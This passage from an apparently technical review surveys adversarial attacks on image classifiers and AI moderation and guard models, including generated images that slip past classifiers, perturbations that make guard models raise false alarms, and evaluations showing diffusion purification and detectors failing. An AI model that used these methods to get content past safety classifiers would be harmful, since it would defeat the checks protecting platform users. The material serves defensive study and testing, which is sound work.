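The researchers also trained a dedicated classifier on about 3,000 illusions, half of them harmless. It caught 94.7% of the hateful illusions in the test set, and its reported precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. The training and test images came from the same collection, so the classifier might do worse on images with new messages or from another generator. All models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and there seems to be no published retest on models from 2026.

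### Moderators that read the rules

Newer moderation systems apply a written policy and often explain their decisions. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained two fairly small models to reason before they judge text, images, video or audio. The training used 181,000 examples, then reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and concise reasoning. The models did better than earlier moderation models on standard tests, but those tests mostly score the final label.

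Whether an image breaks a platform's rules often depends on facts that the image doesn't contain. A graphic picture may be acceptable in a news report or a first-aid lesson but not in a post meant to shock. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the published policies of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 basic rules and 92 relations between them, such as one rule overriding another. It then tests ten vision-language models on 2,166 combinations of image and text.

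The best model scored 64.8 out of 100 at working out how the rules interact, and some models built for safety scored below 7. The models also had to judge whether a case contained enough information for a decision. The best F1 score on this task, averaged over the two possible answers, was 64.5, while a coin toss would score at most about 50. These tests did not include an attacker. A moderator that often fails to notice missing context is likely to remove legitimate posts and leave up harmful ones, whether or not the images are synthetic.

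The test also makes adversarial examples harder to define, because the definition requires people to agree on the correct label. When a decision depends on who posted an image and why, the same image can be permitted in one post and prohibited in another. An attacker could then get a prohibited image past moderation by supplying a false context, even if the model correctly identifies what the image shows.

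### Harmless images that trigger removal

An attacker may also want a moderator to flag harmless images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small changes to ordinary photographs so that four guard models, which screen requests to AI systems, judged them unsafe. The attacker in their scenario shares the photographs publicly and waits for other people to use them. The larger of the two changes they tested caused false alarms in 76% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and the set of photographs, even though the attacker didn't know what text would accompany the image. The attack could also make a guard model report an offence the attacker had chosen, such as a violent or sexual crime.

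These attacks start from a source image and require the guard's weights. Images made against one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to differences in how the guards process images. A service that keeps its model private is therefore much safer from these attacks than one that uses a public model unchanged. Simple image processing helped less. For the smaller change, compression reduced the success rate against one guard from 78% to 71%, and smoothing reduced it to 61%.

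There seem to be no comparable tests of harmless images made without a source image. An attacker might not need gradients to get such images flagged, because existing classifiers already flag many harmless pictures.

False alarms can also overwhelm the people who check them. If an attacker uploads 10,000 harmless pictures that the classifier flags, and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, checking them all takes about 83 hours, or more than ten working days for one person. Genuine cases wait in the same queue. A perceptual hash can group copies of one picture so that a reviewer can dismiss them together, but generated pictures that differ from one another need separate decisions. The platform can reduce this work by limiting uploads from new accounts or reviewing only a sample.

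NCMEC's experience in 2025 illustrates the problem on a larger scale, although no attacker was involved. Unusable submissions from Amazon made up nearly three-quarters of the original total of AI-related reports for the year. Companies also sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, so reviewers had little time to spare.

### The cost of a stricter threshold

The platform sets the classifier score at which it removes an image or sends it to a reviewer. Lowering this threshold catches more prohibited images, including some that an attacker designed to score just below the old one, but it also affects more legitimate users.

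The hate results in *UnsafeBench* give a rough idea of the tradeoff between missing hateful images and flagging harmless ones. Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14.4% and wrongly flagged 42.5%. A platform that switched from Q16 to GPT-4V would catch 162 more of every 1,000 hateful images and wrongly flag 259 more of every 1,000 harmless ones. Since most uploads are harmless, the additional mistakes would far outnumber the additional catches. However, this compares two models rather than one model at two thresholds. The test images also came from searches for hateful content, so ordinary holiday photographs would cause fewer false alarms.

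Users whose legitimate posts resemble prohibited ones lose the most. They include journalists covering violence, doctors teaching anatomy, and campaigners who show a hate symbol to condemn it. A platform can send their posts to a reviewer instead of removing them automatically, but this lengthens the review queue, which an attacker may already be trying to fill.

Relaxing enforcement also has drawbacks. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Rollback Leads to Surge in Online Abuse* (2026) records that abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers on Facebook tripled after Meta cut back automated moderation in early 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, linked the increase to the policy change, although political events could also have contributed. These comments were text, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for images.

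A platform can set different thresholds for different types of content. The threshold can be low for suspected child abuse, where a missed image does severe harm and few legitimate posts look similar, and higher for hate symbols, which also appear in news reports and history lessons. But a false accusation of sharing abuse material can do lasting damage to the person accused, so a reviewer should confirm that a new image shows abuse before the platform acts against the account.

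## Making the classifier itself harder to fool

A stricter threshold shifts mistakes from one group of users to another, while a more robust classifier would make fewer mistakes at any threshold. Researchers designed most robustness methods to stop attackers who alter a source image, and these methods give less protection against attackers who do not need one.

### Protected neighbourhoods

Ordinary training minimises the loss on each training image. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image nearby:

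min over θ of Σᵢ max J(θ, x′, yᵢ), where the maximum covers every x′ with ‖x′ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

In practice, the program attacks each training image xᵢ with several steps of projected gradient descent, then trains the classifier on the result with the original label yᵢ.

A certified defence adds a proof. In randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied to ImageNet in 2019, the program adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and that label wins a share p of the copies, with p above one half, then no change shorter than

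r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length is the straight-line distance. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, r is about 1.16. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, so a change of that length, spread evenly, moves each value by less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same label to a training photograph and to every image whose pixels differ from it only slightly. A perturbation-based attacker starts from a photograph, such as one of a stop sign, and has to keep the changes within that small range. A source-free attacker can use an image that is far outside that range for every training photograph, as long as people still see a stop sign in it. The classifier will label that image too, but it was not trained on images like it, so its label there was never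 checked.

Robustness tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Brightening a whole photograph by nine steps is enough to put it outside the range these tests cover, and an image of a new sign, seen from another angle on another street, is much farther outside it.

Smoothing works on any input, so it can also produce a certificate for the attacker's own image. But the certificate proves only that the classifier gives the same label to every image within distance r of that image, not that the label is correct. If the classifier labels a generated stop sign as a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees that changes within that distance will not correct the mistake.

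In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested a smoothed ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5. It correctly labelled 63.1% of clean images, but only 37.8% of generated adversarial images that differed in fine detail and 21.7% of those that differed in broader style. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) note in *DiffBreak* that certificates of this kind require thousands of noisy samples per input.

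### Training on generated attacks

An obvious defense is to add generated attack images to the training set. Poursaeed and colleagues made such images with StyleGAN, a GAN with separate settings for style and fine detail. They started from a random synthetic image and used the classifier's gradient to adjust one group of settings until the classifier's label changed. For training, they kept only images that fooled the classifier in fewer than ten steps, to avoid unrealistic ones. They also trained classifiers on images from the GAN search by Song and colleagues.

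| Source of attack images | Task | Accuracy on clean images, before and after | Accuracy on attack images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | Scenes | 88.9%, 89.5% | 0%, 78.4% |
| StyleGAN | Faces | 95.7%, 96.2% | 0%, 83.6% |
| GAN search | Handwritten digits | 99.5%, 98.2% | 12.8%, 84.5% |
| GAN search | House numbers | 97.8%, 96.4% | 14.9%, 86.4% |
| GAN search | Faces | 98.0%, 96.9% | 16.2%, 85.9% |

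Training on the StyleGAN images slightly improved accuracy on clean images, whereas adversarial training on small perturbations usually lowers it. Poursaeed and colleagues attribute this to their images looking more like real photographs than those from the GAN search. The labels were also reliable, with the majority vote of three people matching the intended label for 99.2% of the 4,800 images checked. However, the gains are only about half a percentage point, and Poursaeed and colleagues did not compare them with the effect of training on the same number of ordinary StyleGAN images, so extra data of any kind might have helped as much.

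The gains on attack images are harder to interpret. The original classifiers got every StyleGAN attack image wrong, which suggests that the researchers made the images to fool those classifiers. If so, the 78.4% measures how well the retrained classifier handles images made to fool the original ones, whereas an attacker would run the search again on the retrained one.

They also did not test whether the protection carries over to another generator, and tests of this from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. It might carry over if the classifier learns to rely on the object's shape instead of its background, but not if it learns to recognise traces that StyleGAN leaves in its pictures. A fair test would train the classifier on attacks from several generators and measure its accuracy on attacks from a generator it had never seen.

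### Training against perceptual distance

Results for attacks that do start from photographs give some reason for pessimism. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 after different kinds of adversarial training, with figures collected in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022). The warping attack shifts pixels sideways instead of changing their values.

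| Trained against | Clean images | Limit on each pixel | Limit on straight-line distance | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each pixel | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Limit on straight-line distance | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual distance | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |

The last row is a method that Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues published in 2021. It replaces pixel distance with

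d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖,

where φ(x) lists the activations inside a neural network when it processes x. Two pictures that look alike tend to produce similar activations, even if one is slightly shifted or recoloured. In the version shown, φ comes from the classifier being trained. During training, the program looks for the worst image within a set perceptual distance of each photograph.

This classifier does worse than the specialists on their own attacks, but its lowest score is 30.2%, while each of the others falls below 8% on some attack. A defender who cannot predict the attack would probably prefer it, despite the loss of accuracy on clean images.

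When an attack doesn't start from a source image, perceptual training has the same gap as ordinary adversarial training, because its neighbourhoods, though more usefully shaped, still surround known photographs. Perceptual distance measures whether two pictures look alike, and a stop sign in snow does not look much like one in a sunny street, even though people give both the same label. None of the three attacks in the table makes a new scene.

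### Purification by adding and removing noise

Nie and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and put a diffusion model in front of it. Their method, DiffPure, first mixes noise into the input x:

x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n.

Here n is random noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise from x_t, and the classifier labels the result.

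The noise has to be strong enough to hide the adversarial change but weak enough to leave the object recognisable. On CIFAR-10, the best setting was 7.5% of the full noise schedule against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, 10% against attacks that limit the straight-line distance from the original image, and 15% against attacks that warp the image, so larger changes need more noise. In a source-free image, the error may come from the object's design or its surroundings. Noise strong enough to replace those would probably also replace the object that people recognise.

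A formula that Kassis and colleagues quote from earlier work shows why such an image can pass through almost unchanged. If the diffusion model has learned the distribution p of natural images perfectly, the chance that purification turns x into x̂ is proportional to

p(x̂) · exp(−α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α))).

The first factor favours plausible images, and the second favours images close to the input. A photograph with an adversarial pattern added is implausible, so the output tends to be a cleaner picture close to the input. An image from a good generator is already plausible, so neither factor pushes the output far from it.

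Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on AdvDiff, tested this in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*. They report the following accuracies for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet classes.

| Input | Accuracy after purification |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 68.2% |
| Photographs altered by DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model | 59.2% |
| Photographs altered by AutoAttack | 43.9% |
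| Generated images, no attack | 91.5% |
| Generated images, AdvDiff | 24.8% |

Three other diffusion purifiers reached at most 26.7% accuracy on the AdvDiff images. The researchers attribute this to the attack and defence using the same kind of diffusion model. They propose blurring the input and then sharpening it with a different model, trained to increase image resolution. This raised accuracy to only 43.1%. Their accuracy figures against attackers who know about the defence may be too high, because their blurring code blocks gradients and they attacked only the steps after it. An attacker could write a blur that lets gradients through.

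### How purification fared in later tests

DiffPure was known for its results against small perturbations, but later tests did not confirm them. Attacking it properly requires the gradient through the whole denoising process, which takes a lot of memory to compute. Nie and colleagues approximated this gradient. Later researchers computed it exactly by storing the intermediate images and recalculating each step as needed. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last three tests used a larger classifier than the first two.

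| Test | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, approximate gradients | One purified copy | 70.6% |
| Du, Hill and Cai (2026), exact gradients | Average over 50 copies | 42.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, exact gradients | Majority of 10 copies | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, exact gradients | All 10 copies | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, broad changes | Majority of 128 copies | 3.1% |

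The figure for all ten copies matters wherever an attacker can submit the same image again. Purification is random, so an image that fails once may succeed on the next try. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam filters and similar services often let people retry freely.

The broad changes in the last row alter neighbouring pixels together, within a limit on perceptual distance. On ImageNet, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy to zero with all three classifiers tested. Of these attacks, they are the most similar to source-free images, because both avoid the fine pixel noise that purification removes best. *TARO* (2026) confirms that accuracy also collapses with a newer version of DiffPure, and presents a purifier that resists the attack substantially better in the paper's own tests.

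MimicDiffusion, another purifier, builds its output entirely from noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its published accuracy under attack was 92.7%. Kassis and colleagues found that standard software had switched off the gradients through that guidance. With the gradients restored, accuracy fell to 25.8%, even when a majority vote decided the label.

Much of the apparent protection seems to come from randomness. When Nie and colleagues removed the random element from the denoising, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives the attacker the random numbers in advance and finds that these purifiers mostly evade the attack's best direction and do little to remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise finds that purifiers tend to smooth out a perturbation without restoring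 the classifier's original response.

Purification is also slow. Dai, Wang and colleagues measured 13.3 seconds per ImageNet picture for DiffPure. A car at 50 km/h travels about 185 metres in that time. A hospital could wait that long to purify a scan, but it would need a diffusion model trained on similar scans. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, by Du and colleagues, found that purification works less well as the images diverge from the diffusion model's training data.

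### Classifying with the generator

A generator can also do the classifying. An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of a label given the image. A generator that accepts labels models p(x | y), the probability of the image given the label, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) · p(y′),

where the sum covers every label y′ on the list. If all labels are equally common, the best choice is the label under which the image is most probable.

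A diffusion model does not give p(x | y) directly, but its denoising error can stand in for it. The program adds noise n to the image and has the network predict that noise once for each label. It then picks the label with the smallest average error,

‖n − ε_θ(x_t, y)‖².

A picture of a stop sign should be easier to denoise with the label "stop sign" than with "speed limit".

The amount of computation grows with the number of labels. With 1,000 labels and 100 samples of noise for each, classifying one image takes 100,000 runs of the network, while an ordinary classifier needs one. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) say this makes even a full test on ImageNet impractical. A system that only decides whether a disease is present has two labels, so it would need 200 runs with the same number of samples per label, which is more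 realistic.

According to their summary of earlier work, such classifiers make errors more like people's, rely less on misleading cues such as backgrounds, and resist small perturbations. Other researchers have combined them with randomised smoothing to certify their robustness.

In principle, this approach is better suited than the others to defending against source-free attacks. If an attacker asks a generator for a stop sign, the resulting image should be probable given the label "stop sign", and a defender whose generator has learned similar things should choose that label. The attacker therefore has to find an image for which the defender's generator favors a different label than people would. Such images probably exist, because a diffusion model is a neural network with errors of its own. Kassis and colleagues argue that attacks on purification work by exploiting those errors.

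*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, by Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), describes a related method that needs less computation and does not use Bayes' rule. The method runs a noisy copy of the image once through a frozen diffusion model and trains a small classifier on the activations from one layer. Without adversarial training, one version labelled 81% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 46% under AutoAttack.

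The paper's own results gave reason to doubt the second figure. The same version scored 33.4% under APGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, and accuracy under the full set should be no higher. The added noise is random, which can make an attack fail if it does not average over the noise. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with averaging, accuracy fell to 17.3%. For this reason, RobustBench, the standard ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that depend on randomness.

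### Larger models and more data

Adversarial training has improved steadily with scale. Huang and colleagues compare CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with different numbers of synthetic images, all with adversarial changes limited to 8 steps per pixel value.

| Classifier | Synthetic training images | Clean images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
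| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| WideResNet-70-16, a larger network | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Vision transformer | 50 million | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| Vision transformer, also trained to match a diffusion model's activations | 50 million | 95.1% | 72.0% |

The first million images added about eight percentage points to accuracy under attack. The next 19 million added four, though part of that gain came from longer training. On ImageNet, with the pixel limit halved, 4 million synthetic images raised one network's accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 54.3%, and matching a diffusion model's activations raised it to 56.4%. The best version still misclassified 24% of clean images.

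These scores measure resistance to small perturbations, so they are little evidence of how a classifier handles new images. Adding training images covers more of the range of possible images, but the ones added for CIFAR-10 came from a diffusion model trained on the same photographs as the classifier, so they mostly cover areas close to those photographs. The uncovered range is also enormous. If scenes varied in only eight ways, such as lighting, angle and background, with ten settings for each, there would be 100 million combinations, twice the number of images in the largest training set in the table.

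The evidence on defending against source-free attacks is indirect. Collins and colleagues struggled to make convincing images that fooled the large transformer ViT-H, and moderation classifiers trained on generated images handled such images better. Both findings suggest that larger models and more varied training data reduce the errors an attacker can exploit.

An attacker can offset part of that improvement by generating more images. Even if only one in 10,000 fooled the classifier, finding one at AdvDiff's speed would take about 25 hours on average. Getting a protected service to answer 10,000 queries could be harder than generating the images.

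## Rejecting inputs and checking where they came from

A classifier can decline to label an image and leave the decision to a person or another system. A defender can also check whether an image resembles the training data, whether a generator made it, and whether the file carries a trustworthy record of its origin.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest for classifiers that may abstain. Each classifier answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get its code and weights, and each team can submit any images it chooses, up to ten a day. An image counts only if every human judge agrees that it clearly shows a bird, or that it clearly shows a bicycle. If the classifier confidently gives such an image the other label even once, the attacker wins. The first classifier to survive for 90 days would earn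 half the prize money. A classifier that always abstained would never make a mistake, so entrants must also reach 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary photographs.

This standard is very demanding because attackers can test images privately before submitting one. At AdvDiff's speed of nine seconds per image, one graphics card can make 864,000 images in 90 days. If a classifier made confident errors on an average of one in a million such images, and the errors were independent, it would still have a 58% chance of making at least one and losing.

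The full contest seems never to have taken place. The organisers began with a warm-up that used three fixed attacks, two that changed pixels and one that shifted and rotated the image. An ordinary ImageNet classifier got 92.2% of the shifted and rotated images right, but only 1.6% and 4.0% of those with changed pixels. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a classifier that scored 100% on all three attacks. These figures allow each classifier to abstain on a fifth of the images. According to the project's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, the organisers were checking that entry and preparing to launch the contest. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates that announcement to April 2020 and the last change to the code to September 2020.

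The warm-up attacks all started from existing photographs, so a perfect score against them is little evidence of how a classifier would handle images made from scratch. The rules also count abstaining on an attack image as a success for the defender, which it isn't always in practice. A car that cannot identify a sign still has to slow down or drive on. On a platform that sends reviewers the images its classifier abstains on, each abstention helps an attacker who wants to overwhelm the reviewers.

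### Recognising unfamiliar images

A classifier needs a rule for when to abstain. Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data. A simple rule, set out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), uses the highest probability that the classifier gives to any label c:

s(x) = max over c of p(c | x).

The classifier abstains if s(x) is below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the classifier still accepts 95% of ordinary images.

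Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested this rule and similar ones on 14 ImageNet models. At the 95% setting, the models accepted on average more than 60% of the images they should have rejected. The researchers argue that the score measures how sure the classifier is about which label to choose, not whether the image resembles the training data. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "cat" if the picture has a feature that separates cats from dogs, while an ordinary photograph of several objects can get a low score because more than one label fits.

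Adding an "anything else" class helps only with images similar to its training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

Confidence can even rise as an image moves away from the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common type that replaces negative values with zero between layers. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and each label's score is a linear function of the input within each region. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing number α moves the image in a straight line through this space.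 The regions are convex, so the image cannot return to one it has left, and because their number is finite, it eventually stays in one. From then on, each score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others widens without limit. With two labels whose scores are 2α and α, the classifier's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−α)), which is 73% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 10.

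Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to image files, but the problem still occurs. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident about it, then brought the pixels back into the valid range. The classifier was still more than 95% confident about nearly all of the images.

They also trained a classifier to assign every label the same probability when given noise, including noise altered to raise the classifier's confidence. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each CIFAR-10 classifier accepted at the 95% setting.

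| Unfamiliar images | Accepted after ordinary training | Accepted after training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 81.8% | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 0.8% |
| House numbers | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 66.7% | 67.7% |

The new training solved the problem for noise, which resembles the simplest fooling images, and greatly reduced it for house numbers. It made almost no difference for the photographs of other objects and of classrooms, which look more like the training images. A realistic generated image is even harder to reject, because it looks like a photograph and also shows an object on the classifier's list. A rule strict enough to reject a generated image of a stop sign in the snow would probably also reject many real photographs of stop signs in the snow.

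The attacker can also optimise the score that the rule checks. AdvDiff's gradient raises the probability of the wrong label, and once that label is the most probable, its probability is s(x). VENOM stops adding the gradient once the classifier mislabels the image, so a threshold might catch more of its images, but an attacker could keep adding the gradient for longer. More complicated scores have a similar weakness. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites earlier work in which adversarial attacks made out-of-distribution detection significantly less accurate.

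### Detectors of synthetic images

A defender can instead look for traces that a generator leaves in its images. A synthetic-image detector is a classifier that labels each image "real" or "generated". Its main difficulty is that new generators leave different traces from those it learned.

*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares 12 detectors, counting retrained versions separately, on 33 generators absent from the training data. The best detector reached 99.7% accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model, but no detector exceeded 76.4% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its detector, trained on images from a single generator, scored 95% to 98% on collections of images from everyday use, where most competing detectors scored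 46% to 75%. Because results vary this much, a detector's published accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a different set of images.

Detectors make more errors when images are altered after generation. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) applied chains of one to five alterations to images, such as blur, recompression and colour changes. They measured each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a synthetic image higher than a real one. On the hardest altered images, the best off-the-shelf detector had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the best detector retrained on their data reached 0.75. The alterations also made detectors flag more real photographs as synthetic.

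A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many generated images. One of the retrained detectors had an AUROC of about 0.92 on images from one generator but caught only 35% of them at the default threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more but also cause more false alarms.

Detectors do better in milder tests. In *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), one detector's average accuracy on real and synthetic images stayed above 90% after fairly strong blurring, compression or resizing. But images shared online often go through several such changes, and an attacker can choose the ones that best hide the evidence that an image is synthetic.

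Detectors of synthetic images do especially badly on images that have been printed or photographed from a screen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, printed images and then scanned or photographed them, or photographed them on a screen or projector. After this treatment, 16 of 17 detectors caught fewer synthetic images. The share caught by the most accurate detector overall fell from 93.5% to 64.3%, and the share caught by another, DIRE, fell from 89.7% to 1.4%. DIRE also labelled 98.9% of the treated real images correctly, so it was calling almost everything real.

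Even a perfect detector might not help on a road. When a car's camera photographs a generated sign on a post, the result is a real photograph of a real object, so the detector could correctly label it "real" while the sign classifier still misreads the sign.

### Many false alarms for each attack

Attacks are probably rare among ordinary uploads, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that a platform receives 10 million images, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other images. It therefore flags 90 attacks and about 100,000 harmless images, and the chance that a flagged image is an attack is

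90 / (90 + 99,999) ≈ 0.09%,

or about one in 1,100. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 834 hours to check them all. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless image in 111,000.

A second detector would reduce false alarms if its errors were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, both would flag 81 attacks and about 1,000 harmless images, so about one alarm in 13 would be a real attack. In practice, the errors are likely to overlap, since an unusual picture may trigger both detectors.

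Most synthetic images are not attacks, so a platform that looks for attacks by detecting synthetic images would mainly flag people who had posted illustrations, jokes or edited holiday pictures. If a tenth of the 10 million uploads are synthetic, even a detector that never made a mistake would flag a million images, at most 100 of them attacks.

Checking every upload also takes a lot of hardware. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest entry that combines two 7-billion-parameter models and processes 2.21 images a second on one data-centre graphics card. At that speed, a platform with 10 million uploads a day would need about 52 such cards running continuously.

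Detectors are more useful when something else has already narrowed the set of images to check. Suppose users report 1,000 of the uploads, and 50 of these are attacks. The same detector would flag 45 attacks and about ten harmless images, so more than 80% of its alarms would be correct. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report from Microsoft, similarly recommends detectors as an extra line of defence and as a tool for forensic experts who know how detectors fail. It estimates that the company's own detectors could be about 95% accurate, but only on known generators and when nobody has tried to fool them.

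### Watermarks and signed records

An image can also carry a mark of its origin, so that a defender does not have to infer the origin from the pixels. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a company adds to its generator's output for a matching program to find. Google's is called SynthID.

Content credentials are a signed record attached to the image file, following a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The camera or editing program computes a hash of the image, adds a description of how it made or changed the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the image has changed since. A camera or scanner can sign the image at the moment of capture, before anyone can edit the file.

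| Mark | What a valid mark shows | Who has to cooperate | What a missing mark means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A particular company's generator probably made or edited the image | The generator's developer and whoever runs the check | Very little, since another generator may have made the image or someone may have removed the mark |
| Content credentials | Who signed the file and which steps they recorded | Makers of cameras and software, and the platforms that pass files on | Very little, since most files have none and a screenshot loses them |
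| Signature from the camera or scanner | That device recorded this file and nobody has changed it since | The device's maker and every program that opens the file | A reason for suspicion, but only where every device signs |

None of these marks shows that the picture is true. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) distinguishes a file's production and editing history from the event it appears to show, which people have to verify from independent sources. A camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a printed forgery. A mark also doesn't show whether a classifier will label the image correctly.

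Attackers can usually avoid watermarks. According to the Microsoft report, sophisticated attackers will probably be able to remove or undermine every method of marking, and malicious images from open-source models will not carry these marks. Methods such as AdvDiff and VENOM change the denoising steps, so the attacker has to run the generator themselves and can leave out any watermarking code. An attacker who only varies the prompt can use a commercial service, and the watermark may then survive.

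### A hospital, a platform and a road

A hospital archive is the best place to require signatures, because the hospital knows which scanners should supply its images. Once all the scanners sign their files, the archive can hold back any scan without a valid signature, including a synthetic one that would fool both the classifier and a radiologist. The check works even when attacks are rare, because scans from working, properly configured scanners will pass. False alarms would come mainly from older scans, faulty equipment and discs that patients bring from elsewhere. Staff could confirm those scans with the clinic that made them. An attacker who stole a scanner's signing key could still get synthetic scans past the check.

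An open platform cannot reject unsigned images without rejecting most of its users' photographs. It can use watermarks to label pictures from cooperating generators, and credentials can help a photographer show that a disputed picture is genuine. *Dream machine* (2026), a book about the creative economy, points out that what viewers can see of these records still varies by platform. An attacker can post an unmarked image that looks like any other upload, so the platform still depends on classifiers, user reports and, for copies of known material, fingerprint matching.

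A car on a public road photographs physical signs, so it receives no image file whose source it could check. A signature from the car's camera would help against someone who inserted false images into the car's internal network, but the camera would also sign its picture of a false sign. Road authorities could instead publish a signed list of official signs and their positions. A car could trust this list more than an ordinary map, though new and temporary signs could still be missing from it.

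## Testing, monitoring and legal duties

Besides checking where images come from, developers can run image generators against their own classifiers before release and watch for signs of attack afterwards. Some laws require parts of this work, though the main European duty does not apply yet.

### Searching for failures before release

Developers can test a classifier with the methods an attacker would use. They generate images of each object in many settings, run the classifier on them, and have people label the images it appears to misclassify. After retraining the classifier, they repeat the search. Developers also have the classifier's weights, so they can compute gradients that most attackers would have to estimate.

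*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for this kind of search. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and the program fetches matching photographs from a collection of five billion. The user marks a few results as passes, failures or off-topic, and the next round favours images similar to the failures. A language model suggests further descriptions. An image generator could supply the pictures instead of the photograph collection.

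Forty people tried Gao and colleagues' method, which uses the classifier being tested to guide the search for failures, and they found nearly twice as many failures as with a plain search. They found that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly hidden by snow, and that a large ImageNet classifier associated kitchen worktops with the label "microwave". When Gao and colleagues trained that classifier on its failures, its accuracy on new images of the same kinds rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, with no loss on ImageNet overall. This shows that retraining worked for the failures already found. To learn whether others remain, the developer has to repeat the search with the retrained classifier.

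Driving systems without a sign classifier need a different test. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) start from written requirements, such as that the system must not accelerate if a vehicle is within ten metres, in front and in the same lane. The condition becomes a prompt for a diffusion model, and the required behaviour becomes a check on the system's output. Some images from the unmodified model showed oncoming cars or the wrong camera angle, so they trained it further on suitable road images. The check needs no label for the image, but someone still has to confirm that the image meets the condition.

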